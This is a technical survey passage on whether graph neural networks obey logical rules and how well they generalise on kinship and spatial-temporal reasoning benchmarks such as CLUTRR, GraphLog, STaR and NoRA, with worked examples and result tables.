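Unbounded channels have no sound rules. For example, suppose a one-layer network predicts that someone is an adult if their score is at least 1. Each recorded child adds 3 to the score, and each recorded teacher subtracts 1, since most people with teachers are children. Ada has one child and no teachers, so she scores 3 and the network predicts that she is an adult. With two teachers she scores 1, which is just enough. With three she scores 0, and the network no longer predicts that she is an adult. The rule adult(X) ← parent(X, Y) still applies to her, so it is not sound for the network.

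A stricter rule would fail in the same way. If it required five children, they would add 15 points, but 15 teachers would reduce the score to 0. The body of any rule contributes a fixed amount, and enough extra neighbours outweigh it. Morris and colleagues proved this for networks with any number of layers, where the extra nodes are at the far end of a chain leading to the node in question.

They then trained two-layer networks from ten random starts on each dataset, including three inductive benchmarks and LogInfer graphs with simple planted rules. In two of the LogInfer graphs, they planted many more consequences than usual to make the rules as easy as possible to learn. To show that a channel is unbounded, they looked for a negative effect among 1,000 random combinations of input properties and relations.

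After ordinary training, every output channel was unbounded on every dataset, so no Datalog rule was sound for any of the networks. This is stronger than failing to find a sound rule, because it rules out Datalog rules of any length or shape. The networks still reached 94.0% accuracy on the WN18RR benchmark and 99.66% on the WordNet graph with extra consequences.

Unlike the original, their version of R-GCN sums the neighbours' vectors without dividing by a number that depends on the graph, and it predicts relations through pair nodes instead of a separate scoring formula.

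### Removing negative weights

If all weights in A and B are zero or positive, every channel is safe. Morris and colleagues trained such a network, called a monotonic network, by setting negative weights to zero after every training step. They also trained intermediate versions by setting the smallest weights to zero after each pass through the data until more than 0%, 25% or 50% of the output channels were increasing or stable.

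The table compares these versions on two datasets. One is a WordNet graph with two kinds of planted rules, ordinary ones and ones that require a fact to be absent, such as T(X, Y) ← R(X, Y) ∧ not S(Y, Z). The other is an inductive benchmark from NELL-995. All figures are percentages:

| Training | Unbounded channels, WordNet | Ordinary planted rules that are sound, WordNet | Accuracy, WordNet | Accuracy, NELL-995 |
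|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 0 | 89.0 | 60.4 |
| More than 0% increasing or stable | 90.9 | 0 | 79.5 | 61.2 |
| More than 25% | 72.7 | 8 | 71.1 | 67.4 |
| More than 50% | 45.5 | 30 | 69.6 | 71.5 |
| No negative weights | 0 | 52 | 66.9 | 91.9 |

On the WordNet graph, accuracy fell as the number of sound rules rose. This is unsurprising, because rules with "not" require a model to withdraw a prediction when a new fact appears, and a monotonic network cannot do that. On NELL-995, accuracy rose with the number of sound rules. Part of that gain may come from the choice of threshold, since Morris and colleagues note that the benchmarks' validation data contained few useful examples for setting it.

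On graphs with only ordinary planted rules, the monotonic network did about as well as R-GCN or better:

| Planted rules | R-GCN accuracy | Monotonic accuracy | Planted rules sound for the monotonic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, symmetry | 98.95% | 100% | 100% |
| WordNet, hierarchy | 98.87% | 98.75% | 100% |
| WordNet, hierarchy with extra consequences | 99.66% | 99.67% | 98% |
| Freebase, symmetry | 94.03% | 98.11% | 91.4% |
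| Freebase, hierarchy | 92.21% | 97.47% | 54.05% |
| Freebase, hierarchy with extra consequences | 98.87% | 99.67% | 51.9% |

In the last row, the monotonic network got 99.67% of the test facts right, but about half of the planted rules were not sound for it. High accuracy therefore does not show that a model obeys the rules.

Removing negative weights also makes soundness easy to check. Testing the grandparent rule takes five graphs. The first contains only the rule's body, parent(X, Z) and parent(Z, Y), with three different people. The other four are the same except that some or all of the variables stand for the same person. If the network predicts the grandparent fact on all five, the rule is sound on every graph, because any graph to which the rule applies contains one of the five, and further facts cannot lower the score.

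Other work gives complete logical descriptions of monotonic networks. According to *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023), a monotonic network that combines neighbours by sum or maximum is equivalent to a set of Datalog rules with inequalities. *Preservation Theorems for Unravelling-Invariant Classes* (2026) translates monotonic networks into a logic that can express conditions such as "at least two neighbours have this property".

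### Averaging over neighbours

The original R-GCN could also average over neighbours. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, proved that averaging severely limits which rules can be sound, even without negative weights.

Suppose it is a sound rule that anyone with a child who is a doctor is proud. The rule still applies to a doctor's parent who also has many children who are not doctors, so the network must still predict "proud". But the average over that person's children is almost the same as for a person whose children are not doctors, so the network must predict that anyone with a child is proud. By the same argument, every sound rule for predicting relations, within a broad class of ordinary rules, follows from simpler sound rules whose conditions all concern the same pair in the same order. The mother rule, with conditions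 parent(X, Y) and birth-giver(X, Y), has this form, but symmetry does not.

Morris and Horrocks confirmed this on the WordNet graph with planted symmetry rules. Their averaging networks reached 100% accuracy but had an average of only 0.4 sound rules each, whereas all the planted rules were sound for the monotonic networks that used sums. Some sound rules they found on other data were absurd, such as one on LUBM, the artificial university graph, which implied that everything was a publication.

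### Scoring any pair of entities

The monotonic networks of Morris and colleagues can predict a relation only between entities that occur together in a fact. In the six-person family, no fact links Ada directly to Dan, so the networks cannot predict that Ada is Dan's grandparent. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* removes this restriction by adding a scoring function, which computes a score for each relation from the vectors of any two entities.

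The combined model remains monotonic if raising an entry in either vector never lowers the score. RESCAL, which multiplies the two vectors with a matrix for the relation, meets this condition if the matrix has no negative entries. TransE cannot meet it because its formula subtracts one entity's vector from the other's.

With RESCAL and no negative weights, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 88.6% on the WordNet graph with planted hierarchy rules, and 60% of the rules were sound. On the inductive FB15k-237 benchmark, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 91.0%. The number of sound rules can be misleading. With NAM, another scoring function, 970 of the 980 possible one-condition rules on NELL-995 were sound for the monotonic version because it predicted nearly everything, but its accuracy was only 53%.

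Scoring functions also have a problem with chain rules. The network computes each person's vector separately, so the score cannot depend on whether Ada's child and Dan's parent are the same person. For networks that combine neighbours by a maximum, the paper proves that a chain rule can be sound only if a broader rule without this link is sound too. For grandparent, the broader rule could be:

grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z) ∧ parent(W, Y)

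Under this rule, anyone with a child is a grandparent of anyone with a recorded parent. A model of this kind that obeys the grandparent rule on every graph must therefore also predict many false grandparents.

### Counterexamples that may never occur

The proofs of unsoundness use artificial graphs that may never occur in practice. A rule is unsound if it fails on even one graph, and that graph might attach thousands of nodes to a single chain. Morris and colleagues do not report how many extra neighbours it took to erase their networks' predictions. If the number is very large, a network could follow an unsound rule on every graph used in practice. They suggest less strict definitions of soundness as future work.

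Some less strict criteria already exist. Wang and colleagues' rules for a single graph explain every prediction on that graph, though they may miss predictions once the graph changes. Mashkova and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion*, ask only whether a model ranks statements consistently with one knowledge base. Statements that follow from it should rank above those that are merely possible, which should rank above those that contradict it. They tested seven embedding models on ontologies (formal descriptions of classes, such as types of pizza). None of the models met all the criteria, even when they ranked known facts well.

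The reply is reasonable for graphs that resemble the training data, but it gives no guarantee for others. In the example with teachers, a network trained on families with few recorded teachers could classify almost every parent correctly. On a graph built from school and university records, where only the frequencies differ, many parents would have three or more teachers, and the same network would not predict that they are adults.

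When a planted hierarchy rule failed the check for a monotonic network, the counterexample was a graph with only one fact, about one or two entities.

The reply does not affect the incomplete rule lists for Neural LP and DRUM either. Those lists missed most of the models' predictions on the benchmark graphs, so a user who reads them as an explanation of the model is misled on real data too.

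## Tests on longer chains of reasoning: CLUTRR and GraphLog

A system that applies rules such as "a son's son is a grandson" one step at a time, using each conclusion in the next step, should handle chains of any length. Few trained models have been proven to work this way, so researchers train them on short chains and test them on longer ones. Two benchmarks for this are CLUTRR, which uses family relations, and GraphLog, whose relations have no real-world meaning.

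### How CLUTRR builds a puzzle

Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), in *CLUTRR*, created short stories about families, each with a question about how two people are related. A small graph of facts lies behind every story, and studies of rule learners often skip the text and use the graph, which separates reasoning from reading. The generating program works in four steps:

- It creates a random family with parents, children and marriages.
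- It applies a fixed set of kinship rules to this family to add relations such as grandmother and uncle.
- It picks a relation between two people as the answer.
- It replaces the answer with two facts that imply it under one of the rules, then replaces one of those facts in the same way, and continues until it has a chain of k facts.

The names come at random from a list of 300, so they give no clue to the answer. There are 16 rules, each combining two relations into one. These rules use gender-neutral relations such as "child" and "sibling", and they expand to 62 rules when written with gendered relations such as "son" and "daughter".

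In one story, Brett is Frank's father, Boyd is Frank's brother, and Jim is Boyd's son. The question is how Jim is related to Brett. The facts form a single path, since Jim is Brett's son's brother's son, and two rules reduce it to one relation:

- son(Boyd, Brett) ← brother(Boyd, Frank) ∧ son(Frank, Brett)
- grandson(Jim, Brett) ← son(Jim, Boyd) ∧ son(Boyd, Brett)

The order of these steps matters. Combining the other two facts first shows that Jim is Frank's nephew, but none of the rules covers a son's nephew, so the reduction cannot continue. A system must either choose the right order or try several.

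*Differentiable Reasoning over Long Stories* (2022) reproduces a puzzle that requires inferring that a father's sister is an aunt, again with no facts off the path.

The standard splits train on chains of two and three facts, or of two, three and four, and test on chains of two to ten. In their own experiments, Sinha and colleagues used 5,000 training stories and 100 test stories for each length. They kept a tenth of the possible combinations of three or more facts out of training but included every combination of two. A system therefore sees every rule it needs during training and is tested on whether it can combine them.

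### Graph networks lose accuracy with length

Sinha and colleagues gave the graphs to a graph attention network, a graph neural network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. A classifier then predicted the relation between the two people in the question.

The graph network was nearly perfect on held-out combinations of three facts. Its accuracy, like that of every model in the study, fell steadily as the chains grew longer. Adding chains of four facts to the training data helped all the models, and the graph network most. The graph network's design may explain part of its decline. It combined neighbours' vectors for only three rounds, so information could travel at most three facts along the chain. On a chain of ten facts, the vectors of the two people at the ends cannot reflect the four facts in the middle.

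A second experiment kept the chains at two or three facts and added facts that the answer does not need. Supporting facts form a detour between two people on the chain, for example through a sister whom Frank and Boyd share. Irrelevant facts lead away from one end of the chain, such as Jim's marriage. Disconnected facts concern other people altogether. These are the graph network's accuracies in percent, averaged over ten runs:

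| Facts added in training | Tested with none | Supporting | Irrelevant | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 24 | 51 | 80 |
| Supporting | 92 | 98 | 50 | 92 |
| Irrelevant | 92 | 77 | 93 | 85 |
| Disconnected | 75 | 78 | 56 | 96 |

The network trained on plain chains answered every plain puzzle correctly, but only 24% of puzzles with a detour. A detour creates a cycle, which the plain chains never contain. Training on one kind of extra fact helped mainly with that kind. After training on detours, the network reached only 50% accuracy when the extra facts led away from the chain. Disconnected facts lowered accuracy from 100% to 80%, with large differences between runs, although Sinha and colleagues write that such facts caused no drop. High accuracy on held-out combinations therefore did not mean the network had learned to find the relevant path and apply rules along it.

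### Merging relations one step at a time

Later systems reduce the path step by step, as in the example of Brett and Jim. Conditional theorem provers, which generate a few rules for each goal, gave the best results on CLUTRR when Minervini and colleagues introduced them. In *Neural Compositional Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Cheng, Ahmed and Sun (2023) describe a second system of this kind, R5 (recurrent relational reasoning), from 2022. R5 uses reinforcement learning both to extract rules and to reason with them, and stores the rules in a memory that changes as it learns. Cheng, Ahmed and Sun say both systems generalise well to larger graphs but need too much computation to be used for completing large knowledge graphs.

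Their own system, NCRL, aims to do both. Like RLogic, it merges neighbouring relations until one is left:

- It slides a window of two or three relations along the path, and a recurrent neural network turns the contents of each window into a vector.
- A second network scores the windows by how likely their relations are to form a meaningful unit, and NCRL picks the window with the highest score.
- NCRL compares that window's vector with the vectors of all known relations and replaces the window with a weighted mixture of them.
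- It repeats these steps on the shortened path. The weights in the last comparison are the probabilities of the possible answers.

Cheng, Ahmed and Sun give the example of the path "mother's mother's son" in a graph with the relations mother, son, grandmother and uncle. If NCRL merges the first two relations, it gets grandmother, and a grandmother's son is an uncle. If it merges the last two first, it needs a relation for "mother's son", such as brother, which the graph lacks. For such cases, NCRL adds a placeholder that has the same vector as the window (the relations being merged), so the merge can keep the window's meaning even when the graph has no relation for it.

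NCRL trains on random walks through the graph. For each walk, it learns to predict the relation that directly links the two ends, or the placeholder if no relation links them. It uses the same networks for every merge, so unlike Neural LP and DRUM, it has no built-in limit on path length.

Errors can still build up in NCRL because each merge produces a mixture of relations, perhaps mostly "grandmother" with small shares of others, and the next merge starts from this mixture. With windows of two, a chain of ten facts takes nine merges.

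By 2026, systems had come close to solving CLUTRR puzzles given as graphs. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports that the best earlier system in the published comparison answered 98% of ten-relation puzzles correctly.

### GraphLog: 57 sets of rules

CLUTRR has only one set of rules, so a system could succeed because it suits that set particularly well. *Evaluating Logical Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced GraphLog, which contains 57 artificial worlds. The worlds share the same 20 relations, and each has 20 rules from a common pool of 76. Every rule combines two relations into a third, as in CLUTRR. No two rules have the same body, so a pair of relations never leads to two different conclusions. A rule's head cannot appear in its body, which excludes recursive rules such as the one for ancestor.

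Each GraphLog world has 5,000 training graphs, 1,000 validation graphs and 1,000 test graphs. GraphLog builds each graph from a path of two to ten facts in a larger graph that follows the world's rules. It then adds some neighbours of the entities on the path as distractors, without creating another shortest path between the two ends. The system has to predict the relation between those ends. The test graphs contain sequences of relations that do not occur in training.

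Sinha and colleagues tested graph neural networks in four ways. In the basic test, a network trained on one world and answered questions about the same world. In the multi-task test, it trained on many worlds at once. In the third test, it trained on some worlds and then trained further on a new one. In the last test, it trained on one world after another, and the researchers checked whether it could still answer questions about the earlier ones.

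The variety of rules in training mattered most. Networks trained on a more diverse set of worlds generalised better and adapted better to new ones. Attention that takes the relations between entities into account also helped, as did computing each relation's vector from the way the relation occurs in the world's graph instead of storing a fixed vector. A network can compute new vectors for a new world, whereas stored vectors suit only the world they were trained on.

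In the last test, every network lost accuracy on the earlier worlds. The worlds share relations and some of their rules, so a system that stored each rule separately could keep the shared ones. The networks appear to have fitted each world as a whole instead of learning separate rules.

### The prefix shortcut

*Graph-to-Table Interfaces Control Relational Generalisation* (October 2026) shows how a model can fit short chains almost perfectly and still fail on long ones. Cagiano, Molfetta and colleagues turned each CLUTRR path into a row of a table and trained three standard predictors on the rows: logistic regression, CatBoost (which combines many decision trees) and TabPFN-3 (a neural network that makes predictions from a small labelled table without further training). The training rows came from chains of two and three relations, with 80 examples for each answer, and the test rows came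 from chains of four to ten.

Cagiano and colleagues compared three ways of describing a path. The first counts how often each relation occurs, the second counts each pair of neighbouring relations, and the third records the relation at each position. All three also include the path's length. The table gives percentage accuracy on the longer chains. Uniform guessing among the 18 possible answers would give about 6%.

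| Predictor | Relation counts | Neighbouring pairs | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 42.9 | 40.8 | 15.6 |
| CatBoost | 27.2 | 28.5 | 10.9 |
| TabPFN-3 | 28.9 | 15.6 | 10.3 |

The positions contain the most information, since they give the whole path. Counts lose the order, so they cannot distinguish a son's brother, who is a son, from a brother's son, who is a nephew. On the training rows, all three predictors reached about 99% with positions and 76% to 79% with counts. But on the longer chains, counts were clearly better.

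This happens because training chains have at most three relations, so the columns for positions 4 to 10 are always empty in training and the predictors learn nothing about them. On longer chains, the predictors in effect still rely on the first three relations. For example, the path "Brett's son's brother's son's sister" leads to a granddaughter, but its first three relations are those that led to Jim, a grandson, so a predictor that relies on them will tend to answer "grandson".

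Cagiano and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways:

- They emptied the columns for positions 4 to 10 in the test rows, and accuracy stayed the same.
- They gave each row both the counts and the positions. With the correct positions, accuracy was 9 to 13 percentage points lower than with positions taken from another path of the same length. The extra columns therefore did harm because they fitted the training answers so well.
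- They added 20 chains of four relations per answer to the training rows. Compared with adding 20 more short chains, this raised accuracy on chains of four by 37 to 76 points, but changed it by at most 3 points on chains of five to ten.

The last result shows that the predictors learned each length separately. Cagiano and colleagues also trained a small recurrent neural network, which applies the same weights to every relation in turn and so can apply what it learned at one position to the others. It was much more accurate than any of the tables, but its accuracy also fell with length, from 89.8% on chains of four relations to 52.7% on chains of ten.

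Positions are not always the worse choice. On GraphLog, Cagiano and colleagues trained on paths of two and three relations and tested on paths of four and five. These scores, in percent, give every possible answer equal weight:

| Predictor | Relation counts | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29.8 | 23.4 |
| CatBoost | 12.5 | 28.2 |
| TabPFN-3 | 15.9 | 23.8 |

Counts were still better for logistic regression, but worse for the other two. With CatBoost, counts did no better than chance in 30 of the 57 worlds. The depth of its decision trees explains much of the gap. As Cagiano and colleagues increased the depth from one to seven, accuracy with counts rose from 83.0% to 94.8% on the training rows and fell from 20.1% to 12.5% on the longer paths. Deeper trees overfitted to the particular counts in the short paths. Counts were also better on CLUTRR when Cagiano and colleagues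 looked only at chains of four and five, so the smaller jump in length does not explain the difference between the benchmarks.

They also built a control task in which order matters. A regular octagon has 16 symmetries, eight rotations and eight reflections, and the task was to name the single symmetry that results from applying several in a row. Turning the octagon and then flipping it gives a different result from flipping it first. One description of the sequence recorded positions, while a coarser one dropped the order and treated symmetries that differ by a half turn as the same.

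All the scores on the control were between 6.1% and 7.7%, with or without positions, and chance is 6.25%. The control shows that the advantage of coarse descriptions on CLUTRR does not extend to tasks that need the information they leave out. It does not show that recording positions helps in such tasks, because the predictors failed with positions too. None of the three predictors is a rule learner, and all of them were given the path, so the study does not test finding the path in a larger graph.

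### Why soft weights blur as inputs grow

A different problem arises when a system has to pick the right intermediate person from many. To work out how Jim is related to Brett, it has to find Boyd among everyone in the graph. Attention, the standard method in neural networks, gives each candidate w a score s(w) and a share of the total weight:

weight(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T)

The sum runs over all candidates w′, and T is the temperature. Lowering T gives more weight to the candidate with the highest score.

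If Boyd's score, divided by T, is 5 points higher than every other candidate's, he gets 91% of the weight when there are 15 others but only 13% when there are 1,000, because their small shares add up. To keep the right candidate's weight from falling, the lead has to grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A temperature that works on the training graphs can therefore be too high for larger ones.

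Mohsenvand separates this problem from two others. The first is that the best scores move closer together as the number of candidates grows, until small errors in the learned scores decide which candidate ranks first. The second is that a system that passes numbers from one step to the next also passes on their errors.

One of Mohsenvand's experiments isolates the effect of soft weights. A network learned to find the highest-priority item in sets of at most 16 items, using a soft count of how many items outranked each one. Its accuracy fell to 42% on sets of 4,096. With exact counts and no retraining, it was at least 99.96% accurate at every size, so it had learned the right comparisons and the soft count caused the errors.

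### Cold attention on CLUTRR

Mohsenvand's remedy is to set the temperature to zero, hence the name cold attention. The layer keeps a record for every ordered pair of people and updates the records in a loop. For a pair such as (Jim, Brett), it goes through each other person and applies two learned yes-or-no tests, one to the link from Jim to that person and one to the link from that person to Brett. The layer passes on only yes-or-no values and rebuilds its records from these and the input in every loop, so small numerical errors cannot build up. Because yes-or-no tests have no gradient, during training the layer uses them to compute its answers but adjusts its weights as if the tests were smooth.

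For CLUTRR, the record of a pair holds one yes-or-no value for each of 20 relations. The layer also has a table of rules for which two relations combine into which third. It learns this table from puzzles with two relations, and the table then stays fixed. On the Brett story, the first loop derives that Boyd is Brett's son and that Jim is Frank's nephew. The second derives, through Boyd, that Jim is Brett's grandson. The layer tries every intermediate person for every pair, so it does not have to choose an order. This amounts to forward chaining with learned rules. The computation grows with the cube of the number of people, which is manageable for families of this size.

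The layer correctly answered all 826 test puzzles with five to ten relations after training on chains of two to four. In all six training runs, three on each split, it learned exactly the benchmark's 62 rules. For these results, the layer received the relations as graphs. It does much worse when a language model has to extract them from the stories.

The layer missed nine shorter puzzles, for which the benchmark's rules derive two different answers. The larger family from the discussion of Neural LP shows how such a conflict can arise. Suppose a puzzle states that Ben is Kate's husband, Dan is Ben's son and Ada is Dan's grandmother, and asks how Ada is related to Kate. One rule makes a husband's son one's own son, so Dan is Kate's son. Another makes a son's grandmother one's mother, so Ada is Kate's mother. But by the second rule, Ada is also Ben's mother, and a husband's mother is a mother-in-law.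 The three facts do not determine which answer is correct, because Dan has two grandmothers.

A more serious caveat is that Mohsenvand scored four earlier versions of the training procedure on the test puzzles before settling on the final one. The validation puzzles contain only chains of the training lengths, so they did not reveal the failures. The table shows how many incorrect rules each version learned and its accuracy on the whole test set:

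| Version | Extra rules, trained on 2–4 | Accuracy | Extra rules, trained on 2–3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7,938 | 6.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Second | 58–72 | 97.5–98.8% | 65–73 | 78.1–80.8% |
| Third | 89–111 | 46.6–62.9% | 10–15 | 95.5–98.7% |
| Fourth | 0 | 99.1% | 0 | 99.2–99.4% |

The first version accepted all 8,000 possible rules, one for every combination of three of the 20 relations. The later versions show that a list with all the right rules and a few dozen wrong ones can do well or badly. A wrong rule has more chances to apply in a long chain, and once a value becomes "yes", it stays "yes". A chain of two facts has three people and six ordered pairs, but a chain of ten has 11 people and 110 pairs.

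The lead over earlier systems is small. The 826 longer puzzles average about 138 per length, so 98% at ten relations means roughly three wrong answers. The learned table is better evidence than the score, because the 62 rules generate the puzzles and so apply to chains of any length. But the layer's table has the same form as the benchmark's rules, and Mohsenvand chose the rule-finding procedure after seeing test results. It is therefore unclear whether the same procedure would recover the rules of an unfamiliar benchmark.

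## Tests in which one path is not enough: STaR and NoRA

CLUTRR puzzles get harder mainly by getting longer, but a system can still answer them by finding one path between the two people and reducing it to a single relation. In two newer benchmarks, one path is not enough. STaR requires a system to combine what several paths imply, and NoRA also requires it to use facts that are not on any path between the two entities.

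### Why one path answers every CLUTRR question

Every CLUTRR rule merges two neighbouring relations into one, in the form r(X, Z) ← r₁(X, Y) ∧ r₂(Y, Z). *Systematic Relational Reasoning With Epistemic Graph Neural Networks* (Khalid and Schockaert, 2024) proves that if all rules have this form, r(a, b) follows from a graph exactly when some path from a to b reduces to r. The proof is by induction. A recorded fact is a path of one relation. A derived fact r(a, b) comes from two earlier facts, one linking a to some y and one linking y to b. If each of these has a path that reduces to its relation, joining the two paths at y gives a path from a to b that reduces to r.

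A system for CLUTRR can therefore ignore everything off the right path, as R5 and NCRL do. Das and colleagues begin with a case where this approach fails. Proving that Ann is Todd's maternal aunt requires facts about Wes, who is on no path between Ann and Todd.

This resembles the case of Clara, whose marriage to Finn showed that she was Dan's aunt and not his uncle. Suppose Ann is Lee's sister, and Lee is Todd's parent and Wes's wife. Since Lee is a wife, she is Todd's mother, which makes Ann his maternal aunt.

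### STaR: combining partial answers

Khalid and Schockaert built STaR from two established systems, one for reasoning about space and one for reasoning about time. The spatial system, RCC-8, has eight relations, and exactly one of them holds between any two regions. The regions can be apart, touch at the edge, partly overlap or be equal. In the other four relations, one region lies inside the other, with or without touching its edge, and either region can be the inner one. The temporal system, the interval algebra, has 13 relations between periods of time, such as "before" and "during".

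In CLUTRR, two neighbouring relations lead to one conclusion, but in STaR they often leave several possibilities. The following puzzle, with places added to a case from the paper, asks how a park is related to a province. It has two paths:

- The park touches a lake, and the lake lies inside the province, away from the border. The park must therefore partly overlap the province, or lie inside it with or without touching the border.
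- The park contains a forest that reaches the park's edge, and the forest partly overlaps the province. The park must therefore partly overlap the province, or contain it with or without touching edges.

Each path alone leaves three of the eight relations possible. Partial overlap is the only relation that both allow, so the park extends across the border.

The rules behind this example have an "or" in the head, so they are not Datalog rules, and the rule learners described so far cannot express them. A symbolic method called the algebraic closure algorithm can solve such puzzles. It keeps a set of possible relations for every pair of entities, starting with all eight if the graph records nothing. It then repeatedly goes through every third entity g and updates the pair (e, f):

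possible(e, f) ← possible(e, f) ∩ [possible(e, g) ∘ possible(g, f)]

Here ∘ gives every relation that the rules allow for the combination. The algorithm stops when no set shrinks further. For the puzzles in STaR, a relation follows from the facts exactly when it is the only one left in its set.

To generate a puzzle, Khalid and Schockaert chose short paths whose possible conclusions had exactly one relation in common. They then lengthened the paths by replacing single relations with longer paths or small graphs that imply them. The training puzzles had up to three paths of at most three or four relations (the paper gives both figures), and the main test puzzles had up to three paths of nine relations.

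### The Edge Transformer

Bergen, O'Donnell and Bahdanau introduced the Edge Transformer in *Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers* (2021). It keeps a vector for each ordered pair of entities, whereas an ordinary graph neural network keeps one for each entity. It updates the vector of (a, c) by combining the vectors of (a, x) and (x, c) for every entity x, using attention to weight each combination. This is called triangular attention because a, x and c form a triangle.

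Mohsenvand's cold attention layer has the same basic structure as the Edge Transformer, but it passes on yes-or-no values instead of weighted averages of vectors. In the Edge Transformer, every entity can contribute to every pair, so the network is not limited to a single path. *Towards Principled Graph Transformers* (2024) argues formally that this form of attention suits systematic generalisation. According to *Project Auto-World*, the network can express any logical formula that uses at most three variables, including formulas that count. Its drawback is memory use, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of entities.

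### EpiGNN

Khalid and Schockaert designed EpiGNN to imitate the closure algorithm with less memory. The network fixes the source entity of the question, such as the park, and keeps one vector for every other entity. Each vector is a probability distribution over basic relations that the network learns, and describes how the park may be related to that entity. At the start, the park has the relation "identical" with probability 1, and every other entity has equal probabilities for all relations.

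In each round, an entity receives a message from each neighbour. If the neighbour's vector is f and the vector of the connecting relation is r, the message is:

message = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ · rⱼ · aᵢⱼ

The vector aᵢⱼ is a learned distribution over the results of combining basic relation i with basic relation j. EpiGNN then takes the smallest value for each relation across all messages and rescales the result to sum to 1. A second version multiplies the values instead.

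If EpiGNN has learned the spatial rules perfectly, the province in the park puzzle receives two messages. The one through the lake gives one third each to partial overlap and the two ways of lying inside, and the one through the forest gives one third each to partial overlap and the two ways of containing. Taking the minimum for each relation leaves one third for partial overlap and zero for everything else, so partial overlap has probability 1 after rescaling. If the network added the messages instead, as many graph neural networks do, partial overlap would get only one third after rescaling, and the four impossible relations would get one sixth each.

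EpiGNN also runs backwards from the target and combines the two directions at entities along a path, because the order of merging can matter. Khalid and Schockaert proved that the forward network, with suitable weights, matches a weaker form of the closure algorithm that tracks only relations to the source. This weaker form produces only correct conclusions, but it can miss some.

### Results on STaR

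On the spatial puzzles, EpiGNN with the minimum averaged 96% accuracy over all test sizes and scored 80% on the largest puzzles, which have three paths of nine relations each. The Edge Transformer also did well but fell behind on the hardest puzzles.

The gap widened in an extended version with more paths. On spatial puzzles with six paths of nine relations, EpiGNN reached 85% and the Edge Transformer 70%. On temporal puzzles of that size, the Edge Transformer fell to 19%. With eight paths of 15 relations, EpiGNN still reached 74% on spatial puzzles and 77% on temporal ones. The Edge Transformer needed more memory for these puzzles than the graphics card had.

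Much of EpiGNN's success comes from the reasoning steps built into it. When Khalid and Schockaert allowed the vectors to take any values, so that they no longer represented probabilities, average accuracy fell from 96% to 38% on the spatial puzzles and from 99% to 36% on CLUTRR. The user also has to know which kind of problem to expect. The minimum worked better on STaR, while multiplication worked better on CLUTRR and GraphLog, and Khalid and Schockaert found that the training and validation data were not enough to choose between them.

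Khalid and Schockaert conclude that neuro-symbolic methods fail on STaR. Their theoretical argument is sound, because methods that rely on one path, or that cannot represent "or", lack the necessary information. The scores are weaker evidence. On puzzles with five or more relations, R5 and the conditional theorem provers received zero because they took longer than 30 minutes, not because they answered wrongly.

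### EpiGNN and NBFNet on each other's tasks

NBFNet is a graph neural network for link prediction that, like EpiGNN, computes each entity's vector relative to a source entity. Das and colleagues cite the comparison between the two as evidence for the trade-off they describe between deduction and link prediction. The table shows accuracy on CLUTRR chains of ten relations, after training on chains of two to four, and average Hits@10 on four inductive versions of each real graph. All figures are percentages:

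| Test | EpiGNN | NBFNet |
|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR, ten relations | 98 | 53 |
| WN18RR, inductive | 87.1 | 90.9 |
| FB15k-237, inductive | 93.6 | 92.4 |

NBFNet did better than EpiGNN on six of the eight real graphs, usually by one to five points. But its average on FB15k-237 is lower because of one graph, where it scored 83.4 and EpiGNN scored 91.7. The real-graph tests also used 50 random negatives per question. Ott and colleagues showed that a system can largely solve tests of this design by recognising entity types.

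The evidence that NBFNet fails to compose long chains is therefore much stronger than the evidence that EpiGNN is worse at link prediction, where the gap is small and the test cannot separate strong systems well. EpiGNN also makes mistakes on long chains. After training on CLUTRR chains of two and three relations, it answered 85% of ten-relation puzzles correctly, compared with 55% for the Edge Transformer. The published figure for R5 is 97%, although R5 used a different version of the data.

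### How NoRA builds a story

NoRA, which Das and colleagues published in October 2025, goes beyond CLUTRR and STaR. It has 284 rules about families, homes, schools and workplaces, which the system must learn from examples. Of these, 194 derive new facts and 90 are constraints, which rule out combinations such as an underage parent. Each story has 20 to 50 people and places and 30 to 75 facts. Several relations can hold between the same two people, and the system must name all of them. For example, Ann is both Todd's aunt and his maternal aunt.

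Some facts are ambiguous. In an example from the paper, the story contains these facts, among others:

- John is Mary's child.
- John and Eve are schoolmates.
- John lives in Rome.
- Mary and Bob are colleagues.
- Bob lives in either Paris or Rome.

Under NoRA's rules, anyone with a schoolmate is underage, underage children live with their parents, and colleagues live in the same place. John is therefore underage, Mary lives in Rome with him, and Bob lives there too. Paris is impossible because nobody can live in two places.

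### Four measures of difficulty

Das and colleagues measure the difficulty of a question in four ways:

- Depth is the number of rule applications in the shortest proof. Leaving Bob aside, it takes three steps to show that Mary lives in Rome. John is underage, so he and Mary live in the same place, and that place is Rome.
- Width is the number of different proofs needed to cover every way of settling the ambiguous facts. With Bob in the story, the width is 2, with one proof that Mary lives in Rome and one that Bob cannot live in Paris. Without ambiguity, it is 1.
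- Off-path edge count is the number of given facts in the proof that lie on no path between the two entities. For Mary and Rome it is 1, because the proof needs the fact that John and Eve are schoolmates.
- Backtrack load is the number of steps divided by the number of entities in the proof. Merging a path of k relations takes k − 1 steps and involves k + 1 entities, so the load stays below 1.

A question can have a high backtrack load without needing any off-path fact. In another of the paper's examples, Lola is Ram's parent and Ram is Irfan's schoolmate. Proving that Lola and Irfan live in the same place takes six steps and involves three people, which gives a load of 2. The proof uses the schoolmate fact twice, once to show that Ram and Irfan live in the same place and once to show that Ram is underage and therefore lives with Lola. A method that follows the path only once cannot use the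 fact both ways.

The training questions stay within a limit on each measure, and each harder test set exceeds one of them:

| Measure | Training | Test set that exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | at most 6 | more than 6 |
| Width | at most 5 | more than 5 |
| Backtrack load | at most 1.5 | more than 1.5 |
| Off-path edge count | at most 2 | 3 or more |

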